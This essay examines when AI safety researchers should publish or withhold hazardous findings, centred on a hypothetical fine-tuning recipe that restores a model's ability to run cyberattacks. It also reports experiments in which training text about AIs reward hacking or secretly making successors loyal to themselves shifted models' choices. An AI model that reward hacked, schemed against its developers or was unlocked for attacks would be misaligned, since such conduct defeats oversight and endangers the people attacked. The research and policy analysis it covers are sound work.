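# Secrecy and openness in AI safety research

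## What openness and restriction mean in research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part of it that tries to make those systems act as people intend. Researchers publish much of their work as other scientists do, with methods and evidence that anyone can read and criticise. They withhold some of it because a result that helps one reader make a system safe may help another make a dangerous one. In the debate about this practice, openness means making findings, methods and evidence available to anyone who might use or criticise them. Restriction means any deliberate limit on who may see a finding, whether set by the author or by someone else.

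Suppose a company releases a new model and states that the model cannot carry out a long cyberattack without human help. The company also sells a service that lets customers train the model further on their own examples. An alignment researcher at a university uses the service and finds a short training recipe that makes the model carry out such attacks from start to finish. The company had tested the model only before any extra training. Other researchers could use the recipe to confirm that the company's claim is too strong and to run the same check on other companies' models, but a criminal could use it to turn an ordinary model into a capable attacker. The researcher has told nobody yet and has to decide what to do.

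### Merton's four norms

Discussions of what scientists owe one another usually start with *The Normative Structure of Science*, an essay by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942). He inferred four norms from what scientists do and from what makes them indignant. Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria and ignore the race, nationality or standing of the person who makes it. Under communism, which later writers usually call communalism, findings belong to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Disinterestedness depends more on institutions than on character, because scientists have all sorts of motives but have an incentive to be honest when colleagues check their results. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement on a claim until it has survived a test against evidence and logic.

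Communalism and organised scepticism bear most directly on the researcher's choice, and they do not come to the same thing.

Communalism, Merton's norm about the ownership of discoveries, holds that discoverers have no right to keep their findings secret, because every discovery builds on earlier work. He called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. People admired Cavendish's talent but still faulted him for his silence, even though he had nothing to gain by it. Merton saw the same conflict in patent law and cited an American court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public altogether.

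Organised scepticism requires competent critics with enough material to test a claim, but it may not require many of them. Merton wrote that scientists keep each other honest through scrutiny by "fellow experts", and he gave no minimum number. Ten specialists who have the recipe and a month to spare might test the researcher's claim more thoroughly than ten thousand readers who glance at the abstract. If so, she could give the recipe only to those ten and still expose her claim to serious criticism, though she would fall short of communalism.

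Scrutiny cannot be entirely separated from publication. Merton traced the integrity of scientists to the "public and testable character of science", and review by ten chosen specialists is not public. *transparency and openness are ethical* (2021), an essay on research practice, bases its objection on universalism: critics who cannot get the materials, data and code have to accept the result on the reporter's authority. The ten specialists can check the result, but everyone else has to take their word for it. If the researcher chooses them for their employer or their friendliness, she also brings back the personal criteria that universalism was supposed to keep out. It partly answers this objection that most readers of an open paper never rerun the experiment either and rely on the few who do. But any of them could rerun it, and an author who knows this has a reason to be careful.

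Publication does not guarantee scrutiny either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from Merton's norms and codes ten alignment papers for, among other things, any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. None of the ten mentioned one. This is weak evidence because the sample is tiny (the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do runs up to 27.8%), Navaie coded the papers alone, and a paper would not normally mention a replication done after it was published. Navaie proposes combining full transparency of methods with four graded levels of disclosure, to accommodate hazardous and commercially confidential material. These are compatible only if "full transparency" sometimes means transparency to a limited group.

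### Ways of holding a finding back

The researcher could have avoided her problem by never running the experiment, which is the most drastic form of restriction. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways that spreading true information can cause harm or help someone cause it, offers a defence of this choice. It observes that merely thinking about a danger may do more harm than good, since a person with a good idea will want to share it, although Bostrom expects that investigating risks reduces them on balance. If she had not run the experiment, nobody, including the company, would have found out that the claim is too strong. She would not have violated communalism as Merton stated it, because it obliges scientists to communicate what they have found and she would have had no findings to communicate.

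Once she has the result, she can decline to publish. She can still act on what she knows, but nobody will tell her if she has made a mistake. She can instead redact the paper, which means removing specified parts and releasing the rest. For example, she could report that extra training restored the ability and give the test scores, but leave out the recipe. Readers who trust her would learn that the company's tests were inadequate, though they could not repeat her experiment. She can also delay publication, which lets everyone repeat the experiment eventually. Delay makes sense if the danger shrinks with time, for instance because the company will soon screen the training examples its customers submit. It makes much less sense if other models will have the same weakness for years. Or she can limit the audience by sending the full recipe only to the company and a few outside testers. She can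 combine these options, for example by publishing a redacted paper this month, sending the recipe to six testers now, and releasing it to everyone next year.

All of this assumes that the author chose to leave the page out. A journal, an employer or a government could make that choice for her, which would change what the omission means. An author who restrains herself has seen the finding, can explain her decision and can change her mind. Under an imposed ban she can do neither, and whoever imposes it may have interests of their own. The company in the example would probably like to keep secret both the recipe and the news that its claim was too strong.

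Bans can also draw attention to what they prohibit. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This example is weak evidence, because people would not hear about a ban that worked perfectly.

### Withholding, misleading and lying

*The Ethics of Science* (Resnik, 1998) lists honesty and openness as separate principles. A researcher who omits the details needed to reproduce her work is being less open, but she has not necessarily deceived anyone.

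In *Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher James Edwin Mahon arranges acts on a spectrum according to how much people share. Reticence means leaving out what is irrelevant to the exchange, as when a passenger does not tell the stranger in the next seat what he earns. Keeping a secret means leaving out something the speaker believes is relevant and believes the listener does not know. Deception requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe something false. By these definitions, the researcher who omits the recipe keeps a secret, because readers need it to repeat her work. If she prints a weak recipe and lets readers suppose it is the best she found, she misleads them, even if each sentence is true. If she writes that she found no way to bring out the ability, she lies.

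Thomas Carson, whose account Mahon discusses, holds that withholding information can itself amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. A methods section creates such an expectation. Readers will assume that a procedure is complete if it looks complete, and they will assume the same of a company's safety report that appears to list every test. An omission can therefore deceive readers in print even if it would be innocent in conversation. An author can avoid this by adding a sentence that says something has been left out.

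Philosophers disagree about how much justification is needed for withholding information without lying. Sissela Bok holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does, and Mahon treats this as the standard view. Mahon thinks that secrets also need a justification, though a weaker one than lies do. He argues that someone who keeps relevant information from another person, when she would want it in that person's place, treats an equal as less deserving than herself. He grants that good justifications are common, and gives anonymous peer review and the secret ballot as examples.

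The researcher does fairly well on Mahon's test. She could sincerely want others who discover such recipes to keep them from the public, including her. A company that hid a failed safety test to protect its sales would have more trouble passing, since it would hardly want its suppliers to do the same.

### Four things that can be open or secret

Suppose the researcher publishes a redacted paper that keeps the recipe secret. She must also decide whether to reveal that she is withholding something, what rule she followed, and why she thought the rule applied to this case. Any of these can be open while the others stay secret.

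Legal scholars distinguish between hiding information and hiding the fact that anything is hidden. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a study of government secrets, takes the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. An employee who knows her boss held a meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there, faces a shallow secret. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, the secret is deep. She can ask about a shallow secret, argue, or look for the answer, but she can do nothing about a deep one. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson made the same point about citizens and the state. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, depending on how many and what sorts of people know of the secret, how much they know, and how soon they know it. He concludes that governments can defend many shallow secrets but find it much harder to defend deep ones.

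The argument carries over to research reasonably well. Citizens have a stronger claim on their government than readers have on an academic, but Scheppele developed the distinction for private dealings such as contracts, so it does not depend on a state being involved. Researchers who say in a paper that they have left out the recipe are keeping a shallow secret. Other researchers can then ask for the recipe or dispute the decision to withhold it, which they could not do if the omission went unmentioned.

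A notice that something has been withheld can itself reveal useful information. Bostrom points out that an adversary who spots an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable, and that just knowing something is possible can help a skilled person reproduce it. In the example, "a short training recipe exists" is a useful hint.

A rule about what to withhold is usually safer to reveal than the withheld material. *Secret Law* (2018), an article on laws that governments keep from the public, proposes as one principle of reform that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. Similarly, a laboratory could announce that it withholds training recipes that make models better at cyberattacks. The announcement would not reveal any recipe, and outsiders could still object that the rule is too broad or suspiciously convenient. Kant proposed a related test, roughly that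 the principle behind an act must be able to withstand disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies only to the principle, not to the act or its motives, so it could leave room for actual secrecy. The entry also quotes David Luban's practical observation that officials are more likely to write policies that could survive publicity if they think publicity is likely. On that view, the laboratory should publish its rule rather than only consider whether the rule could withstand publication.

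The researcher's reasons for withholding the recipe are harder to publish. To explain why it is dangerous, she might have to say how little it costs and how many models it works on, and a careful reader could learn a lot from both facts. But if she gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell a real hazard from an embarrassing result. She could give her reasons in confidence to someone outsiders trust, which would make her published claim easier to believe. Publishing the rule she followed would also make it easier for them to accept that the recipe stays hidden. This fits the historical argument of *Openness versus secrecy?* that openness and secrecy are often interlocked and may even reinforce each other.

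### Three readings of the openness norm

Whether the researcher violates a norm of science by holding back the recipe depends on what kind of norm openness is.

On a categorical reading, scientists must always share what they find. Merton sounds as if he holds this view when he remarks that scientists condemn suppressing a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. The researcher would have to publish the recipe at once. Redacting it, delaying it or limiting its audience would break the rule, even if she openly said she was doing so. Strangely, she could not make a careful partial release, but she could choose not to run the experiment at all. Taken literally, the rule would also condemn a medical researcher who conceals patients' names.

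On a presumptive reading, openness is the default and anyone who departs from it must justify doing so. Bostrom describes a general presumption in favour of spreading knowledge, with accepted exceptions such as those that protect the impartiality of juries and the anonymity of patients. *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2012) similarly calls openness one of the most important principles of inquiry but allows many good reasons for secrecy. Restriction then conflicts with the norm only if the reason is too weak or the restriction goes further than the reason justifies. The danger of cyberattacks is a serious reason to withhold the recipe, but a poor reason to conceal that the company's claim is too strong. The redacted paper is therefore consistent with the norm, while complete silence probably isn't. The difficulty is deciding which reasons are good, because the 2012 article's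 list includes protecting priority, credit and intellectual property as well as security, and an author who alone judges her own reasons will accept most of them.

On the instrumental reading, sharing is valuable because it produces knowledge. Merton partly supported this reading. He derived the norms from the goal of extending certified knowledge and from the methods of science, but he added that scientists also believe the norms to be "right and good", which the instrumental reading does not require. More sharing may not always serve the goal. Leonelli (2023) argues in *Philosophy of Open Science* that treating openness as the sharing of resources can narrow the range of approaches in research and make its results less reliable. She prefers to understand openness as making judicious connections. On the instrumental reading, a researcher should ask which arrangement would get her claim tested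 best. If ten good testers would find whatever errors the whole world would find, giving the recipe only to them does not conflict with the norm.

Ten chosen testers might not catch every error that open publication would. John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper both held that claims earn acceptance by surviving criticism, and the decisive criticism may come from someone the researcher would never have thought to invite. If so, restriction loses some knowledge even on the instrumental reading, which values openness only as a means to knowledge, and she has to weigh that loss against the attacks she hopes to prevent. She can't use this reading to judge how much the attacks matter, because it counts only knowledge. But the size of the loss is a factual question, which depends on how many errors the testers would miss that open publication would have caught.

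## What makes a finding hazardous

Whether the researcher should accept any loss of scrutiny depends on how dangerous her recipe is. Writers on AI safety often call a dangerous finding an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

This definition covers far more than weapons. Bostrom's examples include a job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival, and a firm whose competitor learns its production methods. Neither case has to involve malice, and the public may even benefit. By the same definition, news that the company's safety claim was too strong is an information hazard for the company, because it could lose customers. That would be an odd reason for the researcher to keep quiet.

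Bostrom didn't intend the label to settle such questions. He declined to estimate how common or serious the harms in his catalogue are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He says anyone drawing conclusions about policy would have to do that first. If the recipe is an information hazard, publishing it could cause harm, but the researcher still has to ask who might be harmed, how likely that is, and what readers would gain.

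He also limits the definition to true information, although false information can hurt people too, for instance by persuading them that a carcinogenic drug is safe. This limit suits stolen blueprints better than AI research, because fiction and mistaken predictions may affect a model that trains on them.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb.

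An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent possibility, even if the facts are already public. A person who wants to do harm has many options and must search for an effective one. If experts publicly focus on viral attacks, they may signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders identify their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their findings are to an attacker.

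The recipe could be hazardous in all of these ways. The training examples and settings are data. The claim that brief extra training brings out the ability is an idea. If the researcher gives a talk about why this weakness worries her most, she draws attention to it even without giving details.

Redaction removes the data but leaves the idea in print. It can also worsen the attention hazard by drawing attention to what is hidden, as the *Spycatcher* ban did. Thick black bars across the methods section might do this. A plain sentence saying that the paper omits the training details would probably attract less interest.

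### Why some writers say "exfohazard"

People on internet forums about AI risk shortened Bostrom's term to "infohazard", which some used for information that harms whoever learns it and others for information that is dangerous if many people learn it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wanted to keep the word for the first sense. His example in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* is a spoiler, since someone halfway through a novel might pay a penny not to hear the ending.

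Yudkowsky distinguishes information that harms the person who knows it from information that is harmless to that person but dangerous if it spreads. His example of the latter is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person, who could even sell it, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody. His more realistic example is the DNA sequence of smallpox. Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had picked up mystical connotations from its use for thoughts that harm the thinker, and that people would carry these over to ordinary dangerous knowledge. He considered calling such knowledge a "sociohazard", preferred another forum user's "outfohazard", and ended up with "exfohazard".

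The new word has not replaced "infohazard". One reader replied that people in biodefence sometimes use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should be able to keep doing so. *What are information hazards*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, found no established term for hazards that harm only the knower and suggested "knowledge hazards". According to *Can knowledge hurt you*, Anders Sandberg uses "external information hazards" for information that is dangerous if it spreads.

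The distinction matters because an exfohazard does not endanger the person who holds it. The researcher may even benefit from being the only one who has the recipe, since she can keep studying it while her rivals cannot. Her claim that others should not see it therefore deserves more suspicion than a spoiler warning does. The category is also easy to define too broadly. *Can knowledge hurt you* includes corporate trade secrets, though a leaked trade secret may harm only the firm that lost it. Only harm to people at large should count in decisions about publication.

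Alignment research could be hazardous in three main ways. It could speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. It could help people misuse AI. Or its texts could end up in AI systems' training data and change how those systems behave.

### Findings that speed up capabilities

Speeding up capabilities can do harm without anyone intending it. For example, an engineer might use a paper about making models easier to steer to build a more powerful product, which leaves everyone with less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Bostrom describes a similar military case, in which a country far ahead of its enemies may be worse off for inventing the next weapon because the design leaks and both sides get more destructive technology sooner.

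Not every alignment finding has this effect. Nate Soares (2018), explaining MIRI's research strategy, illustrated the difference with two examples from mathematics.

Some discoveries add to the understanding of calculation without making it faster, and interval arithmetic is an example. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so their calculations accumulate small rounding errors. An ordinary program returns a single number, and the user hopes the error is small. Interval arithmetic instead returns a lower and an upper bound on the true answer. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This guarantee takes extra computation, because the computer has to work out two numbers instead of one. Interval arithmetic also offers no faster way to multiply matrices, which is most of the work in running a modern AI model. Soares thinks researchers should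 spread alignment findings of this sort as widely as possible.

Soares's other example is probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning and still underlies how they think about their algorithms. It played this role even though it cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Soares finds it plausible that a successful theory of how to build alignable systems would also open up new directions in capabilities research. In that case, he is much less sure that publishing it would do good.

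Researchers can't easily tell which sort of finding they have. Soares says it is very hard to know what ideas an insight may lead to five or ten years later, and he treats many insights near alignment as potentially relevant to capabilities until someone proves them harmless. This was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping most of its results internal by default. Requiring such proof is too strict a test for individual findings, because hardly any could pass when nobody can prove that an idea will never contribute to capabilities.

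MIRI's worry about logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, looks like a false alarm. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes, recalls that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous before releasing it. Soares reports that machine learning researchers do not use it. But a few years of disuse can't show that it is harmless if the worry is about what it might lead to in ten years.

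The danger also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. If existing methods are about to produce AI with general human-level abilities, a new theory has little time to influence capabilities research, and most of its effect will come from direct use on those systems. Someone who expects advanced AI soon has less reason to withhold abstract theory than someone who expects it in thirty years. Soares accepted this argument but did not rely on it, because MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing. The argument does not apply to a training trick that engineers could use next week.

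### Findings that help people misuse AI

The recipe is dangerous mainly because a criminal could use it. Bostrom calls information that strengthens an enemy an "enemy hazard". How much the recipe strengthens anyone depends on what they already have. A well-funded intelligence agency may have found a better one, and an incompetent thief may be unable to use the training service. The researcher should worry most about people who could follow the recipe but could not have written it. The recipe would also help the company fix the problem. Whether attackers or defenders gain more, known as the offence-defence balance, varies from one finding to another.

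A finding can be hazardous even if the researcher never publishes it. Bostrom's definition includes information that might spread, so a dangerous recipe on a badly protected university server counts. He also points out that military researchers create hazards for their own side when spies steal their blueprints.

A finding can also do harm in more than one way. If the recipe works because it trains models unusually efficiently, companies could use it to make all sorts of models more capable. And once the paper is online, it may become training data for the next generation of models.

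### Texts that shape the models trained on them

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes science fiction about murderous computers and alignment papers about how an AI might deceive its developers. Alex Turner (2025) suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict such text becomes more likely to act like the AIs described in it. If he is right, an alignment paper could do harm even if no human reader ever misused it.

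An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 supported part of the idea. The AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, describes how researchers trained the company's model, Claude, on one of two sets of fake documents. In the first set, Claude constantly engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In the second, it never did. The model trained on the first set was more likely to cheat when it could. But even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of this tendency. The researchers had also added the documents in a separate round of training, which probably gave them more influence than they would have had among billions of other pages.

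In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in pretraining. They trained four versions of a small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. One version trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written to look like research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and stories, that made up roughly 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

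The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team held back the remaining 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

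| Training text | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect on how often the model made misaligned choices. Removing text about AI reduced these choices on both sets of questions. Adding documents about misaligned AIs increased them by only six percentage points, and only on the questions the documents covered. Even with those documents, the model chose the misaligned action about half the time, as it would by chance.

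After all four models went through the same post-training, the one with the extra misalignment documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. But the harmful effect could survive post-training when they added the documents late in pretraining. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. With instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one with ordinary text and the same instructions.

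This evidence bears only indirectly on whether to publish an alignment paper. The filter removed nearly everything about AI, from film plots to technical articles, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 45% to 31% came from removing alignment research. The synthetic documents were also unusually concentrated, with about 2,800 for every question they covered. The team could not afford to repeat the training runs, so a six-point gap might partly reflect chance variation between runs. A small model's answers to two-option questions also show little about what a much more capable system would do with real tools.

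Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a misaligned action and rejected it. A text can evidently discuss misalignment in some detail and still make a model more aligned.

### Should people stop writing about misaligned AI?

The AI Futures Project has a stake in this question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems develop goals of their own. Tice and colleagues based some of their test questions on the scenario. Readers had told the group that such stories might bring about the dangers they describe. The group replied that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and hardly at all like a film robot. The group also expected pretraining text to matter less as companies spend more on training models by trial and error on hard problems.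 In its view, that training is a more serious danger because it can reward a model for pursuing success at any cost.

Tice and colleagues' results only partly support this reply. Post-training removed the effect of the misalignment documents in their main experiment but left much of the effect of the good examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports other reasons for caution. Researchers at Anthropic found that standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely in chat-like exchanges but did not stop it misbehaving when it worked through tasks on its own. Evan Hubinger, one of those researchers, has also warned that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because their training text is much more negative about superhuman AIs. Experiments on small models like those of Tice and colleagues can't settle whether he is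 right.

The AI Futures Project also argues that any single text is "a drop in the ocean". Turner agrees, and added a notice to his essay saying that people who are pessimistic about AI should keep sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of tokens. In the discussion below the essay, however, he wrote that public discussion does some harm if the effect is strong and developers do nothing about it. These views are consistent, since one essay may have a negligible effect even if a whole genre has a large one. A few texts may also have more influence than others. One expert told the AI Futures Project that papers about a named model's misconduct are a greater concern, because a later model might identify with that model.

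A reader of Turner's essay argued that writing about misalignment would have been a mistake only under very special conditions. If training on unfiltered human text almost never produces misaligned AI, the writing did no harm. If unfiltered text is dangerous for other reasons, people need to discuss the danger in order to avoid it. The writing is a mistake only if human text would be safe without it, and even then *2001: A Space Odyssey* has already made it unsafe. This is a good argument against blaming whoever wrote about misalignment first. It is a weaker reason to write more, because it depends on the hazard being all or nothing. If the effect grows with the amount of text, later writing could still make things worse.

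Whatever the size of the effect, developers can limit it without hiding anything from human readers. They can leave the texts out of the training data or, as Tice and colleagues did, add better ones. Website owners can also ask web crawlers to skip certain pages, though some will ignore the request. These measures would not work for the recipe, because the people who would misuse it read the same journals as everyone else.

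Another reader pointed out that filtering has a drawback, since an AI system can't do much to help align other systems if it has never learned how they fail. Tice and colleagues found that filtering helped much less than adding good examples, and that doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. They still think filtering may be worthwhile for some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models. Researchers who publish papers have to rely on developers to do any of this. Developers have a reason to, since their own models would misbehave, but they may not yet feel much urgency. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical".

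### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the researcher had tried six recipes and none of them had worked. Publishing this would save other testers some effort, but it would also shorten attackers' search. Her negative result is therefore a hazard on Bostrom's definition, though usually a small one. Many negative results are not hazards at all. For example, Tice and colleagues found that stories featuring kind AIs worked much less well than their main set of documents, and it is hard to see how anyone could misuse that. Reports of failed defences are more hazardous. If the researcher reports that the company's new filter does not stop the recipe, attackers learn that they can ignore the filter.

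A proof that something is possible is an idea hazard, and how much it helps an attacker depends on how much doubt it removes. If experts already assume that extra training can bring out the ability to carry out cyberattacks, a paper confirming it gives attackers little. If most experts thought it impossible, attackers would learn from the paper that looking for a method is worth the money. But surprising results are also the ones other scientists most need to hear about. Redaction doesn't help here, because the title alone may give the result away.

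Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it can't guide someone who is still finding out whether a result is true. Suppose the researcher's test had a bug that counted failed attacks as successes. Her recipe doesn't work, so it isn't an information hazard by that definition, but she has no way of knowing that and keeps it secret. The secrecy protects nobody, and because few people can check her work, the bug may go unnoticed for years. She has to ask how likely the recipe is to work and how much harm it would do if it did.

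False text may be no safer than true text as training data. The synthetic documents about AIs described events that never happened, yet they changed how the models answered. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so strictly speaking it excludes these documents, but a definition suited to AI research would have to include some fiction.

Suppose a colleague collects forty published weaknesses of AI models in one article and ranks them by how easy they are to exploit. The article is an attention hazard even though every weakness is already public, and the ranking itself may be new information. But defenders would want the same list, and few literature reviews could be published if any increase in attention were enough to rule them out. A better test is how much work the article would save an attacker.

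Tice and colleagues released about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, including the ones about misaligned AIs. They acknowledged that someone could use such text to make a model worse, but they judged the effect modest and noted that anyone who wants a misaligned model has simpler ways to get one.

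## Whether to publish, and who should decide

The researcher's recipe would help criminals carry out attacks and help the company prevent them, so knowing that it is hazardous isn't enough for her to judge whether publishing it would lead to more successful attacks or fewer. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes working this out by assessing the finding's offence-defence balance. The term comes from international relations, where scholars use it for how easy it is to attack with a technology, such as the machine gun, compared with defending against it.

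### What each side gains

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the finding and would not have got it anyway. Criminals might discover it themselves or learn it from other criminals. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and expertise. Publication therefore most helps people who could use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

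The zone differs for each part of a paper. An original insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Finished code mostly helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the description. If a researcher explains why the recipe works but withholds the code, she hinders an ordinary thief but hardly affects an intelligence agency.

Defenders, too, benefit from a finding only if they didn't already have it and can use it. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters. In AI, the defenders are often large technology companies whose many researchers may well find a weakness first, though the company in the example evidently hadn't. Even a useful warning protects nobody until someone has developed a working fix and the people at risk have adopted it.

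Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside an argument they often make, that withholding a finding is pointless because someone else will soon publish it, and to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. If ten teams each publish because the other nine would, each is right about the others, but together they could have withheld the finding. Their advice goes too far when the finding is already in print, since silence then protects nobody. But a guess about what rivals will do is a much weaker reason to publish. GovAI, a research organisation, discusses a similar argument by AI companies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that weakening their safeguards adds little risk if a competitor's are already weaker. GovAI points out that a company can't easily judge a competitor's model or safeguards, so it may weaken its own by mistake. A researcher knows even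 less about other teams' unpublished findings.

### Weaknesses that engineers can and cannot patch

The case for publishing weaknesses is strongest in computer security. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a software flaw is easier than making a scientific discovery. Security researchers therefore usually warn the software maker first and publish later.

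Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with weaknesses that have no easy fix. A paper on how to make a dangerous virus does little for defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV. A blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

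They think that many misuses of AI resemble the master key more than the software flaw, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. That habit is useful, and no software update can change it. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but only if someone monitors the calls and tolerates false alarms. Attackers can also learn to evade a detector. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

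Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They support this with reasoning and examples but did not count attacks before and after publication, so "a significant fraction" could mean a tenth or a half. They also considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of science, so a paper could make misuse worse and still be worth publishing.

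The recipe falls somewhere between the software flaw and the imitated voice. The company can screen training examples on its own service about as easily as it could fix a website. But it can do nothing about models that people have already downloaded, and if the recipe works on those, everyone the attackers might target has to defend themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose that if the researcher says nothing, there is a 2% chance that someone will attempt a serious attack of this kind in the next year, and a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is then 1%. Suppose also that publication doubles the chance of an attempt to 4% but leads companies to improve their defences. The risk falls to 0.8% if the improvements cut the success rate to 20%, but rises to 1.6% if they cut it only to 40%. To cancel out the doubled chance of an attempt, they have to halve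 the success rate to 25%.

These figures hold only if the better defences are ready on the day of publication. If they take six months, and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average success rate is 35%, even though it ends at 20%. The risk is then 1.4%, which is higher than with silence. For publication to be no riskier than silence over the year, defenders would have to finish within two months.

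Silence is also less safe than it looks if criminals may find the recipe themselves. If they did, and attempts doubled as they would after publication while the defences stayed as they were, the risk would be 2.0%. With the weaker defences, which leave a 1.6% risk after publication, publishing is safer than silence only if the chance that criminals find the recipe themselves is above 60%.

The researcher could also tell only the company. If better defences then cut the success rate to 20% and nobody else learned of the recipe, the risk would be 0.4%, half that of the best public outcome. So the security case for publishing depends on defenders doing more after a public warning than after a private one. They might, because publicity embarrasses slow companies and reaches people the researcher would not have thought to tell. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post on sharing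 new dangers only with those best placed to act, points out that this would make it harder for researchers outside the major organisations to work on the risks that leading groups take most seriously.

She could measure some of these numbers, though not the most important ones. She can get a rough laboratory success rate by running the recipe against the company's current filter and counting how often it works. She can't measure the success rate after publication, because it depends on defences that nobody has built yet. The chance of an attempt depends on the plans of people she has never met, and serious attacks are too rare for her to estimate it from past cases. To tell whether publication raises or lowers the risk, however, she only needs to know how much publication multiplies the chance of an attempt, not that the chance is 2%. If publication triples the chance, for example, it lowers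 the risk only if the success rate afterwards is below about 17%. The 2% matters when she compares the risk with the other benefits of publishing.

To get some idea of how likely others are to rediscover the recipe, a researcher could give a competent colleague only what is already public and see how long she takes to find it. The replication of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was a less fair test. In 2019, after OpenAI withheld the full version, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same. But they already knew that the model existed and how OpenAI had built it. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, many people who could never have had the original idea can reproduce a result from a paper.

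### Where later writers agree and disagree

People who favour openness still rely on the comparison with computer security. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco and describes the safety benefits of open AI as a natural extension of the long debate about security tools. It cites the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus that releasing such tools helps defenders more than it helps adversaries, many of whom would get the tools anyway. This is good evidence about security tools, but it doesn't answer Shevlane and Dafoe's objection that lessons from computer security may not apply where nobody can issue a patch. The paper also concentrates on open models and safety software, and defenders can use software such as a content filter every day, which they can't do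 with an attack recipe.

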